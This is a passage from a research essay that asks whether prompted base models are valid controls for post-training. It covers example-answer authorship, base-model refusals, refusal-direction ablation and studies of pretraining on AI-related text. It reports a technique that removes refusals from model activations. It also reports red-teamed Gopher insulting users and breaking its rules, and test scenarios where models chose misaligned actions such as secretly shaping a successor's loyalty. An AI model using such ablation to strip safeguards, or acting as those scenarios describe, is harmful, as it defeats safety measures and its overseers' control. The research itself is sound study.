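| Examples added to URIAL | From Instruct-SkillMix | From Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7.52 | 7.46 |
| Two | 7.47 | 7.69 |
| Three | 7.43 | 7.68 |

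On AlpacaEval 2.0, which was not used to choose the examples, three from Evol-Instruct also came out slightly ahead, at 9.22% against 8.55%. So the weaker collection contains examples as good as the stronger one's, at least for this model, and a particular answer in it may be better than its low average. Likewise, a few human-written answers drawn at random from a forum might do badly while a careful selection did well. If a tuned assistant did the selecting, though, its preferences would still influence the prompt.

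Lin and colleagues, who designed URIAL, checked its robustness by replacing their three examples with three others, and they report almost the same average score. This shows that the prompt does not rely on a lucky choice of questions. The check doesn't test the effect of a different writer, because the same people wrote the new examples in the same style.

### No assistant-free answers

None of these experiments includes answers free of an assistant's influence. They compare an assistant with its imitators, two collections that were probably both written by assistants, or the imitators with themselves. All the prompts with examples therefore carry some of that influence, and we can't tell from the differences between their scores how a base model would do without it.

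Another of Huang and colleagues' experiments resembles the missing comparison, but its two datasets differ in size as well as in who wrote the answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 base models either on LIMA, whose 1,000 examples they describe as created by humans, or on about 56,000 examples from a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. On the first questions of MT-Bench, the models trained on GPT-4's answers scored higher at every model size.

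| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 4.10 | 4.86 | 5.85 |
| Alpaca, answered by GPT-4 | 5.45 | 5.95 | 6.64 |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of having people rather than an assistant write the answers, because Alpaca also has over 50 times as many examples, different questions and different training settings. LIMA also had some assistant involvement. Which dataset did better depended on the test. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, LIMA was ahead by 0.7 and 2.1 points for the two larger models.

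The refusal experiment also shows why assistant-free answers would be hard to compare fairly. Suppose someone who had never used an assistant answered the question about torture with "No, and you shouldn't either. Go to the police." The answer doesn't sound like an assistant's, but it refuses more plainly than GPT-4 did, and a small base model might become safer with it in the prompt. If the same person had offered only sympathy and advice, the model might become less safe. A researcher who knew only that a person had replaced an assistant could easily attribute either change to the writer, when it came from whether the answer contained a refusal.

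## What would answers from people or older models show?

Some example answers written without tuned assistants already exist. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind wrote sample conversations to make base models behave like assistants. The prompts worked fairly well, but users could easily provoke the models into bad behaviour. Tuning later made such models more resistant. It is harder to be sure that answers from other sources are free of assistant influence, because people writing after ChatGPT's release may have used it, and many older models had post-training of their own.

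### Two prompts from 2021

Anthropic's prompt has fourteen invented conversations. According to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, two Anthropic researchers wrote them ad hoc, and the paper mentions no help from a model. jareddk published the prompt's full text in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*.

The assistant in these conversations is very different from URIAL's. It opens without a greeting, rarely makes a list, and often asks what the person means before it answers. When someone asks about the 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Google or Wikipedia because it doesn't remember the election well. It answers only when pressed, then asks the person to check the answer. In another long conversation, it helps someone work out how they feel about a friend's parenting, as a counsellor might.

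Nobody in the fourteen conversations asks for help with anything dangerous, so the assistant never refuses such a request. The closest it comes is declining to say whether women should stay home as housewives, and even then it offers to explain different views and ends by setting out the UN's position on women's rights. The opening description of the assistant covers helpfulness, politeness and honesty, but not harmful content. The prompted models' harmlessness scores still improved, so the models must have connected the assistant's general manner with avoiding harm, and they could only have learned that connection in pretraining.

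DeepMind's prompt was for Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) prints the prompt in full and explains that the researchers wrote both sides of the conversation by hand. The prompt is about 800 tokens long, somewhat shorter than URIAL. It opens with a short introduction describing Gopher as knowledgeable, respectful and truthful, followed by a series of questions from a user. One question is whether Joe Biden is a better president than his predecessor, and the reply written for Gopher is "I was trained not to have opinions on political, social, or religious issues."

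That sentence could have come from ChatGPT, but people wrote it a year before ChatGPT, and it wasn't true, since Gopher had had no such training. A refusal in an AI's voice is therefore poor evidence that a tuned assistant wrote an example. Other lines in the prompt would be out of character for a modern assistant. For example, when the user asks how clever it is, Gopher says it is a genius and particularly proud of its creativity.

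Without the prompt, Gopher answered the question "What am I thinking?" with a diary entry, a remark about the Golden Globes, or a string of existential questions. With the prompt, it could hold a conversation about cell biology, though it made mistakes. It also told one user that South America has no French-speaking countries and that it had no doubts about its answers.

The researchers compared this prompted model with a version of Gopher that they had trained further on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, taken from web pages laid out like interview transcripts. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred each version half the time. Both versions had the prompt, so the tie suggests only that more web dialogue adds little to a good prompt, not that a prompt can replace post-training. The further training also used no dialogue written to show how an assistant should behave and no data on people's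 preferences.

Without the prompt, larger versions of Gopher continued toxic text more toxically than smaller ones did. With the prompt, and with toxic questions instead of toxic text, the larger versions tended to be slightly less toxic. *Scaling Language Models* notes that Anthropic also found that prompting stopped toxicity from rising with size. Both prompts and both companies' models predate ChatGPT, so the effect cannot have come from imitating it.

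But the good behaviour was fragile. When other researchers used Gopher to generate hostile questions for its prompted version, that version insulted the user and recited discriminatory jokes. Occasionally it cited a rule in its instructions and then broke it.

### How the prompted models compared with tuned ones

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues compared a prompted base model with tuned versions of the same model in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They gave Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter base model, a handwritten prompt, which they revised after seeing how the model behaved. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn Chinchilla into an assistant called Sparrow. The tuned versions normally had the same prompt, so the comparison measures what tuning adds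 to the prompt.

All these models could search the web and cite what they found. When searching was optional for the prompted model, people judged 70% of its cited answers to be plausible and supported by the evidence. The fine-tuned model scored 57%, and the reinforcement-learning version scored 68% when reward models were used to select between one answer with a search and one without. However, the prompted model cited evidence for only 70% of the questions that needed it, compared with 84% to 87% for the other two, and it may have skipped the harder ones. When the researchers made it search every time, the share of its cited answers judged plausible and supported fell to 61%.

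Tuning made more difference when people tried to make the models misbehave. Each participant tried to get the model to break an assigned rule, such as not making threats. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of conversations. It did much better than the prompted model on most rules, but no better on several others, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues report that the prompted model seldom produced harmful language unless users behaved adversarially. In this case, a prompt not derived from ChatGPT gave decent behaviour in ordinary conversations, and tuning mostly made that behaviour harder to disrupt.

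OpenAI used GPT-3 with a prompt as a control in its work on InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 to find the two prompts that best made it follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time when GPT-3 had no prompt and 71% of the time when it had the winning one.

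These percentages give a rough share of the gap closed if we assume, as Elo ratings do, that the log odds of one model beating another equal the difference in their strength:

[ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) − ln(0.71 ÷ 0.29)] ÷ ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) = (1.73 − 0.90) ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.48

So the prompt closed about half the gap, though given the margins of error on the two percentages, the share could be anywhere from 28% to 64%. The test requests also came from users of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

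Post-training had a small influence on this control too, because the winning prompt was the one whose outputs scored highest with the reward model that OpenAI had built to train InstructGPT. Choosing one of four prompts conveys at most two bits of information, but the people who write prompts evidently don't always decide which one is best.

Anthropic later distilled its fourteen conversations into the weights of a 52-billion-parameter model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this model as a baseline for their tuned assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) dropped the distillation step because reinforcement learning improved the model much more. The prompt could still have contributed a lot if reinforcement learning taught the model the same things again, along with others.

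The 2021 prompts cannot have been copied from ChatGPT, but they may still reflect the influence of people who wanted to build something like it. Anthropic's researchers described the assistant they hoped to train, and the company then trained models starting from that description. Later assistants may therefore resemble the prompt because it influenced them. The prompt contains the aims of post-training but none of its results. When a base model follows such a prompt, this shows that it learned enough in pretraining to act as an assistant, but not that it would have done so without the prompt.

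### Answers written for training

Developers have paid people to write many answers, some of which would suit a base model's prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of their answers must be free of any assistant's style, since there was hardly an assistant to copy. But OpenAI set the contractors' priorities, and during training it put helpfulness to the user first. A prompt that used their answers would therefore still reflect the company's policy, even though no tuned assistant wrote them.

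Anthropic hired professional writers to play the part of a helpful, honest assistant. Crowdworkers preferred answers from the company's best tuned model to the writers' answers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, but if judges do prefer a tuned assistant's answers, a base model that imitates a professional writer may score lower than one that imitates the assistant, even if it is just as accurate and clear.

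Later collections may include text written by an assistant and may also reflect what an employer wanted. Databricks, a software company, had its employees write the 15,000 examples in Dolly in the spring of 2023 and told them not to use generative AI. No Robots, which Hugging Face released later that year, has 10,000 examples written by skilled annotators and follows the categories in OpenAI's InstructGPT work. Open Assistant's volunteers also wrote many of their answers after ChatGPT had become popular.

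An instruction not to use AI helps only if people follow it. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30% did so when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut this by about half. Summaries are unusually easy to hand over to a model, and a company's own employees may behave differently from anonymous crowdworkers, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much of Dolly or Open Assistant came from ChatGPT. But they are a good reason not to treat the label "written by humans" as a guarantee that no model was used.

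Forum answers are safer if they were posted before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The people who wrote them were helping one another, and no developer was telling them how an assistant should sound. Zhou and colleagues selected *LIMA*'s forum answers for their style. A random sample of old answers would avoid that bias, but it would include some that are rude, wrong or hard to follow without the rest of the thread.

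There is little evidence about what happens when human answers of this kind go into a base model's prompt. Han never tested Open Assistant's original answers. Others fine-tuned models on those answers and on *LIMA*'s data, but fine-tuning can teach a model things that a few examples in a prompt cannot.

### Do older models solve the problem?

If example answers are taken from an older model to avoid ChatGPT's influence, the model's training matters more than its age. InstructGPT and text-davinci-003 both had post-training, so their answers count as assistant-written. Compared with GPT-3's answers, InstructGPT's were better suited to a customer assistant, more often followed explicit limits such as a maximum length, and less often contained made-up facts. A base model shown those answers could pick up any of these post-training traits, even though the answers predate ChatGPT's.

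Some early tuned models had little of an assistant's style. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on Flan and on a similar collection called T0, which both consist largely of standard language tasks such as classification and short factual questions. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and people preferred InstructGPT to each of them in nearly four comparisons out of five. Answers from these models would reflect some post-training but contain few greetings and probably few refusals. That makes them useful for separating an assistant's style from the effects of tuning in general, but using them would not remove the effects of tuning altogether.

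Answers with no influence from post-training would have to come from older base models, such as the original GPT-3 or Gopher, but their quality is a problem. Gopher's answers included the wrong value for e^(iπ) + 1 (2 instead of 0) and the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open. If a newer base model did badly with such answers in its prompt, it would be hard to say whether this was because the assistant's influence was absent or because the model had just copied careless work. A person could correct the errors, but the answers would then be partly that person's writing.

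### A base model's own answers

A base model can also write the example answers itself, which would seem to remove every outside influence. In the nearest published work, *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) gave a model a test question, asked it to write several similar questions with answers, and put these in the prompt before it attempted the original. They compared the results with those from the same number of human-written examples.

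GPT-3.5 did about as well with examples it wrote itself as with examples written by people. When the examples included step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 33.5% of problems on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, with its own examples and 31.2% with people's. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it solved 77.0% with its own and 77.4% with people's. On about 22% of the 1,319 arithmetic problems, though, it got the right answer with one kind of example and a wrong answer with the other. Weaker models in the GPT-3.5 family did worse with their own examples than with people's.

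The accuracy of the examples may matter too. Li and colleagues checked 20 arithmetic problems that GPT-3.5 got right and 20 that it got wrong. The self-written examples were all correct for 13 of the problems it got right and 2 of those it got wrong. Bad examples could have caused the wrong answers, but hard problems might also have caused both.

These results don't settle the question about assistants, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the main models in the experiments, are tuned, so their own answers are already written by assistants. The tests also have right answers, so a greeting or an appropriate apology doesn't raise the score. The results do suggest that examples written by people have no special advantage when a capable model only needs to see what kind of problem it has.

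An untuned model would need more help. Many of its attempts would wander off or turn into a list of questions, so somebody would have to choose the usable ones, and that choice lets in a person's preferences. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of harmful requests. If it answers one such request 16 times, the chance that at least one answer is a refusal is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

Someone looking for a refusal among the model's answers would therefore usually find one and could use it as an example in the prompt. Every word would come from pretraining, but the prompt would suggest a writer who refuses, even though the model usually complies without that example.

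Choosing the best of N answers makes any particular answer at most N times as likely to appear in the prompt as choosing at random would, a limit of log₂ N bits. With 16 candidates, that is 4 bits per answer, or 12 bits for three answers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, about 11 bits were enough to make an unlikely assistant the most likely writer. Selection can in principle add a policy on refusals, though not much knowledge.

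Selection also improves a base model's answers. Glaese and colleagues had the prompted Chinchilla write eight responses and used reward models to choose the best, and people preferred these responses more often than those produced without selection. Chinchilla's weights had not changed, but the reward models had learned from people's judgements, so selecting with them did part of what post-training does. A researcher who picks out a base model's nicest answers by hand does much the same on a smaller scale. Choosing at random among correct and complete answers would reduce the influence of the researcher's taste, though someone would still have to decide what counts as complete.

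### What each author's answers should do

Suppose people, older models and tuned assistants answer the same example questions, and their answers are equally accurate, long and clear about what they refuse. Who wrote the answers should still affect the base model's behaviour if the examples carry over effects of the assistant's post-training, but should hardly matter if they only bring out what the base model learned in pretraining. The result could differ between behaviours, with authorship affecting refusals but not factual knowledge, for instance. The predictions below are for the base model's answers to new questions.

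| Author of the example answers | If the answers import post-training | If they only reveal what pretraining holds |
|---|---|---|
| A current tuned assistant | Highest helpfulness scores, with that assistant's habits and refusals appearing on requests unlike the examples | The same scores as with any other clear, correct answers |
| People before ChatGPT, as in the 2021 prompts or old forum posts | Lower scores and fewer refusals on new kinds of harmful request | About the same scores and refusals as with a current assistant's answers |
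| People after ChatGPT, as in Dolly or No Robots | Results closer to a current assistant's the more the writers used ChatGPT | No difference between writers who used ChatGPT and writers who didn't |
| An older tuned model, such as text-davinci-003 | The older model's habits and its pattern of refusals | About the same results as with people's answers |
| The base model itself, chosen at random from its correct answers | Some gain over no examples, mostly from answering the question at all | Nearly all the gain that a current assistant's answers bring |
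| The base model itself, chosen by a person for quality | Closer to an assistant the more candidates the person chooses from | No further gain over random choice |

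## Had the base model already read assistant answers?

Example answers written by people can keep an assistant's influence out of the prompt, but the base model may already have been trained on assistant answers. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where people have been posting ChatGPT's answers since November 2022. Developers have also started adding tuned assistants' answers to pretraining text. Both practices put some results of post-training into the base model's weights, and changing the example answers can't remove them.

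If a model uses the examples in its prompt to infer what kind of writer it is imitating, an assistant-styled answer may work mainly by leading it to imitate assistant answers it read in pretraining. In the earlier invented example, the prior odds were 100 to 1 against the writer being an assistant, and three examples without a refusal gave a 48% chance of refusing the next harmful request. If assistant transcripts in the pretraining text shorten those odds to 10 to 1, the same three examples give an 82% chance. With plain answers that either writer might have given, the same change in odds raises the chance only from 6% to 13%.

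### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse only in post-training. They gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model made from each one. The prompts contained no example answers. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

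On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Matching phrases is a crude way to detect refusals, because it misses refusals that are worded differently and counts replies that merely say the model doesn't know how to help. But the low rate on harmless requests shows that the base models weren't producing these phrases at random.

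Kissane and colleagues warn that the exact rates depend on the prompt. When they used the markers that Gemma's chat version expects, its base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so they changed the markers slightly. They were surprised that Qwen's base model had no trouble with its chat version's markers. It is hard to see how the model could have learned to handle them so well without reading text laid out as chat.

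They also looked inside the models. Following earlier work on chat models, they computed a "refusal direction" from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Adding a multiple of r to a base model's activations made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether r came from the base model or from its chat version. To remove the direction, they replaced each activation c with

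c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. In these two families, post-training seems to strengthen a mechanism that the base model already has. That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, but both models finished pretraining after ChatGPT's release, so they could have picked up the mechanism from ChatGPT's own refusals.

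### Models from before ChatGPT

LLaMA 1 is the exception, because all its web text dates from before November 2022. Kissane and colleagues found that it still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can refuse without having been trained on ChatGPT's refusals.

LLaMA 1's refusals, though, were often short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, the chat model made from it, gave long moral explanations. Adding LLaMA's own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Post-training may therefore have changed more in LLaMA than in the newer models. The absence of ChatGPT's text could explain the difference, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, and one old model isn't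 enough to separate the two explanations.

A comment under the post adds results for a second old model, Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. With only labels for the user and the assistant in its prompt, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt, it refused 100%, though many of these refusals were also incompetent. That two-sentence prompt describes a chat with an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention harm or refusing.

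Kissane and colleagues had removed this system prompt when they tested LLaMA 1, because they didn't want in-context learning to help the base model "cheat". The Pythia result shows how much that decision mattered, since a general description of an assistant was enough to make the model refuse every harmful request, even though its training data can't have included any ChatGPT output. It also shows that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of assistant-like behaviour, because Pythia's perfect score was partly due to its confusion.

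Readers of the post suggested several other sources for the newer models' refusals. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content, which could leave refusal as the most likely response to a harmful request. Qwen2's pretraining text included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and one commenter suspected that the same was true of Qwen 1.5. This commenter couldn't explain LLaMA 1's refusals and later withdrew the comment, but still thought that filtering and synthetic data might explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

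The remaining explanation is that people also refuse requests. One commenter guessed that apologies like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online, which would fit LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals. Another pointed out that human assistants often turn down harmful instructions, so a model that continues an assistant's side of a conversation should sometimes refuse them too. A third added that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples.

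Of these explanations, only ordinary human refusals can account for Pythia and LLaMA 1, so they probably explain the basic tendency to refuse. They are a less convincing explanation for the polished refusals of Qwen and Gemma, many of which Kissane and colleagues found surprisingly similar to a chat model's.

Much of the work on in-context alignment by Han, Lin, Lake, Huang and their colleagues used Llama 2, and Kissane and colleagues give September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as the knowledge cutoff of its 7-billion-parameter base model. Apart from any traces InstructGPT had left on the web by then, the training data of these base models contained no assistant answers. URIAL's rules alone made the largest Llama 2 model much safer, and they can't have done so by evoking ChatGPT transcripts from its training data. In those studies, the assistant's influence came almost entirely through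 the prompt. The Mistral and Llama 3.1 base models in the later studies came out after ChatGPT, so assistant answers could have influenced them through their training data as well as the prompt.

### How much of the web did assistants write?

The amount of such text has grown quickly. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and ran two programs that detect AI-written text. They corrected for the programs' mistakes, partly by checking how often the programs flagged pages from before 2022, when there was little to detect.

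The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards from the August 2026 figure, about 11% of pages contained such text in January 2025:

23.7 − 8.1 × 1.6 ≈ 10.7

The growth came mostly from obscure sites. The figure reached 27.5% for pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, but only 11.6% for pages on the most central ones.

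These percentages overstate how much of a base model's training data shows an assistant talking with a user. A roofing contractor's page written by ChatGPT, for example, may have the even tone and tidy lists of an assistant's prose, but it contains no user, question or refusal. Pretraining sets also draw on many years of crawls, so their share of AI-written text is probably lower than the latest crawl's.

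However, developers select which web pages to use. *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2's report on its open models, describes a filter that scores each page for quality. AI2 trained the filter on several collections as examples of good text, including UltraChat and WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. For each topic, the highest-scoring pages can appear up to seven times in the final mix, and the lowest-scoring ones are removed. A page that a person wrote in 2015 can therefore get more weight because it resembles a conversation with an assistant. *LIMA*'s selection of forum answers had a similar effect, but on a thousand examples rather than trillions of tokens.

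### Assistant answers that developers add

Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which trains the model on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. They usually release the resulting model as the base model. *Olmo 3* gives the full composition of its midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, which adds up as follows.

| Kind of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
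| Synthetic mathematics and Python code | 29.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Synthetic reasoning, much of it from other models | 8.3% |
| Flan | 5.0% |
| Tülu 3, AI2's own fine-tuning data | 1.1% |
| Web pages, academic papers and other code | 42.5% |

Tuned assistants wrote some of this data directly. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. AI2 says it included instruction data to prepare the model for post-training.

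The smallest row, Tülu 3, matters most for a prompted control. It is a set of requests and answers for supervised fine-tuning, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Safe Data* that it includes two safety data sets of the kind that teaches models to refuse. It has 1.1 billion tokens, about a million times as many as URIAL's prompt. AI2 put blank lines in place of the special markers that separate chat turns, so the conversations look like ordinary text, much as the examples in a prompted control do.

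In the earlier comparison, OLMo-3-7B's tuned version refused more often than its base version. But the base model had probably learned some of its refusals from fine-tuning data. If so, the difference understates how much such data contributes to refusals.

AI2 is unusual mainly in how much it discloses. Its previous model drew on a midtraining collection with 17 billion tokens of Flan, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists as instruction data. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens for pretraining, in formats that include textbooks, question-answering and instructions. This is a likely reason that Qwen3 base models write orderly lists and keep a consistent persona without any examples, while Llama 3 base models often don't. For a more recent Qwen model, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that a tuned Qwen assistant wrote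 question-answer pairs based on web pages, and also wrote long transcripts in which an agent completes programming tasks.

According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its pretraining collection. About 6.5 trillion of these are rewritten web text, some of it turned into questions and answers.

A base model pretrained on one of these mixes has already had much of the training that the word "base" is supposed to rule out. How to assign credit for its behaviour then depends on the purpose. Pretraining is the stage that produced its refusals. But some arguments for alignment by default suppose that models learn good behaviour from human writing, and a refusal that the model copied from an earlier assistant is poor evidence for this, because somebody trained that assistant to refuse.

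### Refusals in pretraining by design

Some researchers put refusals into pretraining deliberately. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had language models turn the most harmful web pages in their collection into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines. They instructed the models to have the assistant acknowledge the request without judgement, say clearly that it can't help, explain why, offer an alternative where possible, and stay respectful. URIAL's reply about torturing a friend does nearly all of this. For variety, the researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, such as student and teacher.

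They also had models rewrite less harmful pages with explanations of the dangers, and turned the refusals into educational articles. With these and other changes, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model completed harmful prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a model with ordinary pretraining. Neither model had any post-training.

Maini and colleagues built up the mix step by step to find out which changes mattered. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after post-training and some further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

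| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations too | 25.1% |
| With moral education too | 20.0% |

The second row counts somewhat against the idea that filtering made Gemma 2 refuse, since a model trained only on safe pages did worse. But that model was tested after post-training, and its filter was much stricter than usual, so the result is only indirect evidence about base models. The refusal conversations lowered compliance by another 8.5 points.

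More recent work inserts a tuned model's judgements throughout the corpus. Li and colleagues split web text into short segments and added a verdict after each one from a small Qwen model trained to classify content. Each verdict was "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The text had 100 billion tokens and each segment had a few hundred, so there were hundreds of millions of verdicts. After fine-tuning in the same format, their model resisted attacks better than both a model with standard pretraining and the model from Maini and colleagues.

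Someone could prompt one of these base models with an old forum answer that no assistant had influenced, and still get a courteous refusal with a reason and an alternative. That refusal would follow a format that researchers had specified for an assistant.

### A word that points to training data

An experiment with Olmo 3 shows that a small cue can make a base model write like one kind of training document. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter base model mathematics problems with no example and no instruction to reason. When they made it begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. "Okay" is the first word of 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining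 data.

To test whether this association was responsible, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining mix and trained the model again. The new model solved 37.2% of the problems when its answers began with "Chicken", while a model trained on the unedited mix solved 2.4% with the same opening. In one failure, that second model invented a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one in its prompt. The word's effect evidently depended more on what had followed it in training than on its meaning.

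Refusals showed a similar pattern. An apologetic opening made the base model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and moved its activations closer to those produced by refusal text in the training data. Wang and colleagues didn't edit the refusal data, so the evidence for a causal link is weaker here than for reasoning.

Wang and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer, whereas a prompted control supplies earlier answers for the model to imitate. The two methods are probably related, because URIAL also has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. If a base model has read many assistant answers that begin with a greeting or an apology, three examples that begin the same way could be enough for it to draw on all of them. A short prompt would then seem to achieve a lot, because the model would already have learned how an assistant behaves. This can't be true of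 every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found no opening that improved its reasoning, and they suggest that its training data may explain the difference.

### Changing only what a model reads about AI

Pretraining text, such as news stories, films and research papers about AI, can also describe assistants without containing any of their answers. *Alignment Pretraining* measures the effect of such text with four base models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, to find documents about AI and replace them with other documents. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the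 other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. 2,671 of the scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the researchers had generated synthetic documents to match them. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

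| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The matching documents closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 for each question, so the drop from 45% to 9% might only mean that the model had learned the answers. The drop from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence that it had learned something general about how AI assistants behave.

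The effect lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the tuned version of the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the tuned version of the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Adding the documents late also worked. Without that system prompt, the tuned models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the documents ran throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they came only in the last 1% of base-model training.

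These results warrant caution because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task, the models were small, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition. Tuned models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also wrote the synthetic documents, so the documents' effect could come partly from how an assistant writes about good conduct rather than only from the conduct described.

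All four base models answered the same questions with the same prompts. As controls for post-training, they would give four different estimates of how much alignment comes from pretraining, and rewriting the example answers wouldn't make their pretraining any more similar. A result from one prompted control is therefore specific to the text that model was pretrained on and the date of that text, which is the reason to vary the training date as well as the author of the examples.

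The error can also go in either direction. Assistant transcripts in the pretraining text probably make a base model look better behaved than human writing alone would, which makes post-training look less important. Stories about treacherous AI seem to have the opposite effect, since removing most text about AI lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. A recent base model was trained on plenty of both, and its score as a control doesn't show which had more influence.

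## Which conclusions about pretraining survive, and what experiment would test them?

Researchers have used prompted base models to support three claims that are easily confused. The ability claim is that a base model can behave like an assistant. The default claim is that it does so without being shown how. The share claim is that pretraining accounts for a particular share of a tuned assistant's behaviour, such as 70%. If example answers bring the results of post-training into the prompt, the ability claim is almost unaffected, the default claim needs a different kind of evidence, and the percentages behind the share claim are probably too high.

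### The ability claim

The best defence of the prompted control is Lake and colleagues' argument that whatever a prompt can consistently evoke was already in the model. A prompt changes no weights, so this holds no matter who wrote the examples. If a base model reads three of ChatGPT's answers and then answers a question on a new topic equally well, it already had the ability to do so.

The argument needs a limit on what the prompt supplies, because any base model can copy a paragraph from its prompt. A prompt that includes a summary of the answer comes close to that limit. URIAL stays well within it, since its three examples are unrelated to most test questions.

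The evidence for ability is also stronger for single answers than for conversations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* includes a rare test of GPT-4's base model, prompted with URIAL. On the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, the base model scored 7.96 out of 10 and the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96. On the follow-up question, they scored 5.04 and 9.03. Adding more good examples helped other base models, but their scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, still below those of the tuned models.

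These failures don't refute the ability claim, because a better prompt might still have worked, as one did for Llama-3.1-8B once the examples included follow-up questions. A single working prompt is enough to show that the model has the ability.

The claim about ability survives, but it is modest. By the same argument, a base model can insult people, invent facts and help with a burglary, because prompts can evoke those behaviors too.

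### The default claim

The argument from Lake and colleagues gives no reason to expect a model that can both refuse and comply to do one rather than the other. Experiments with example answers cannot show what a model does without them, even if the examples' writer had never seen an assistant. The claim about default behavior therefore has to rest on tests of base models that get no examples.

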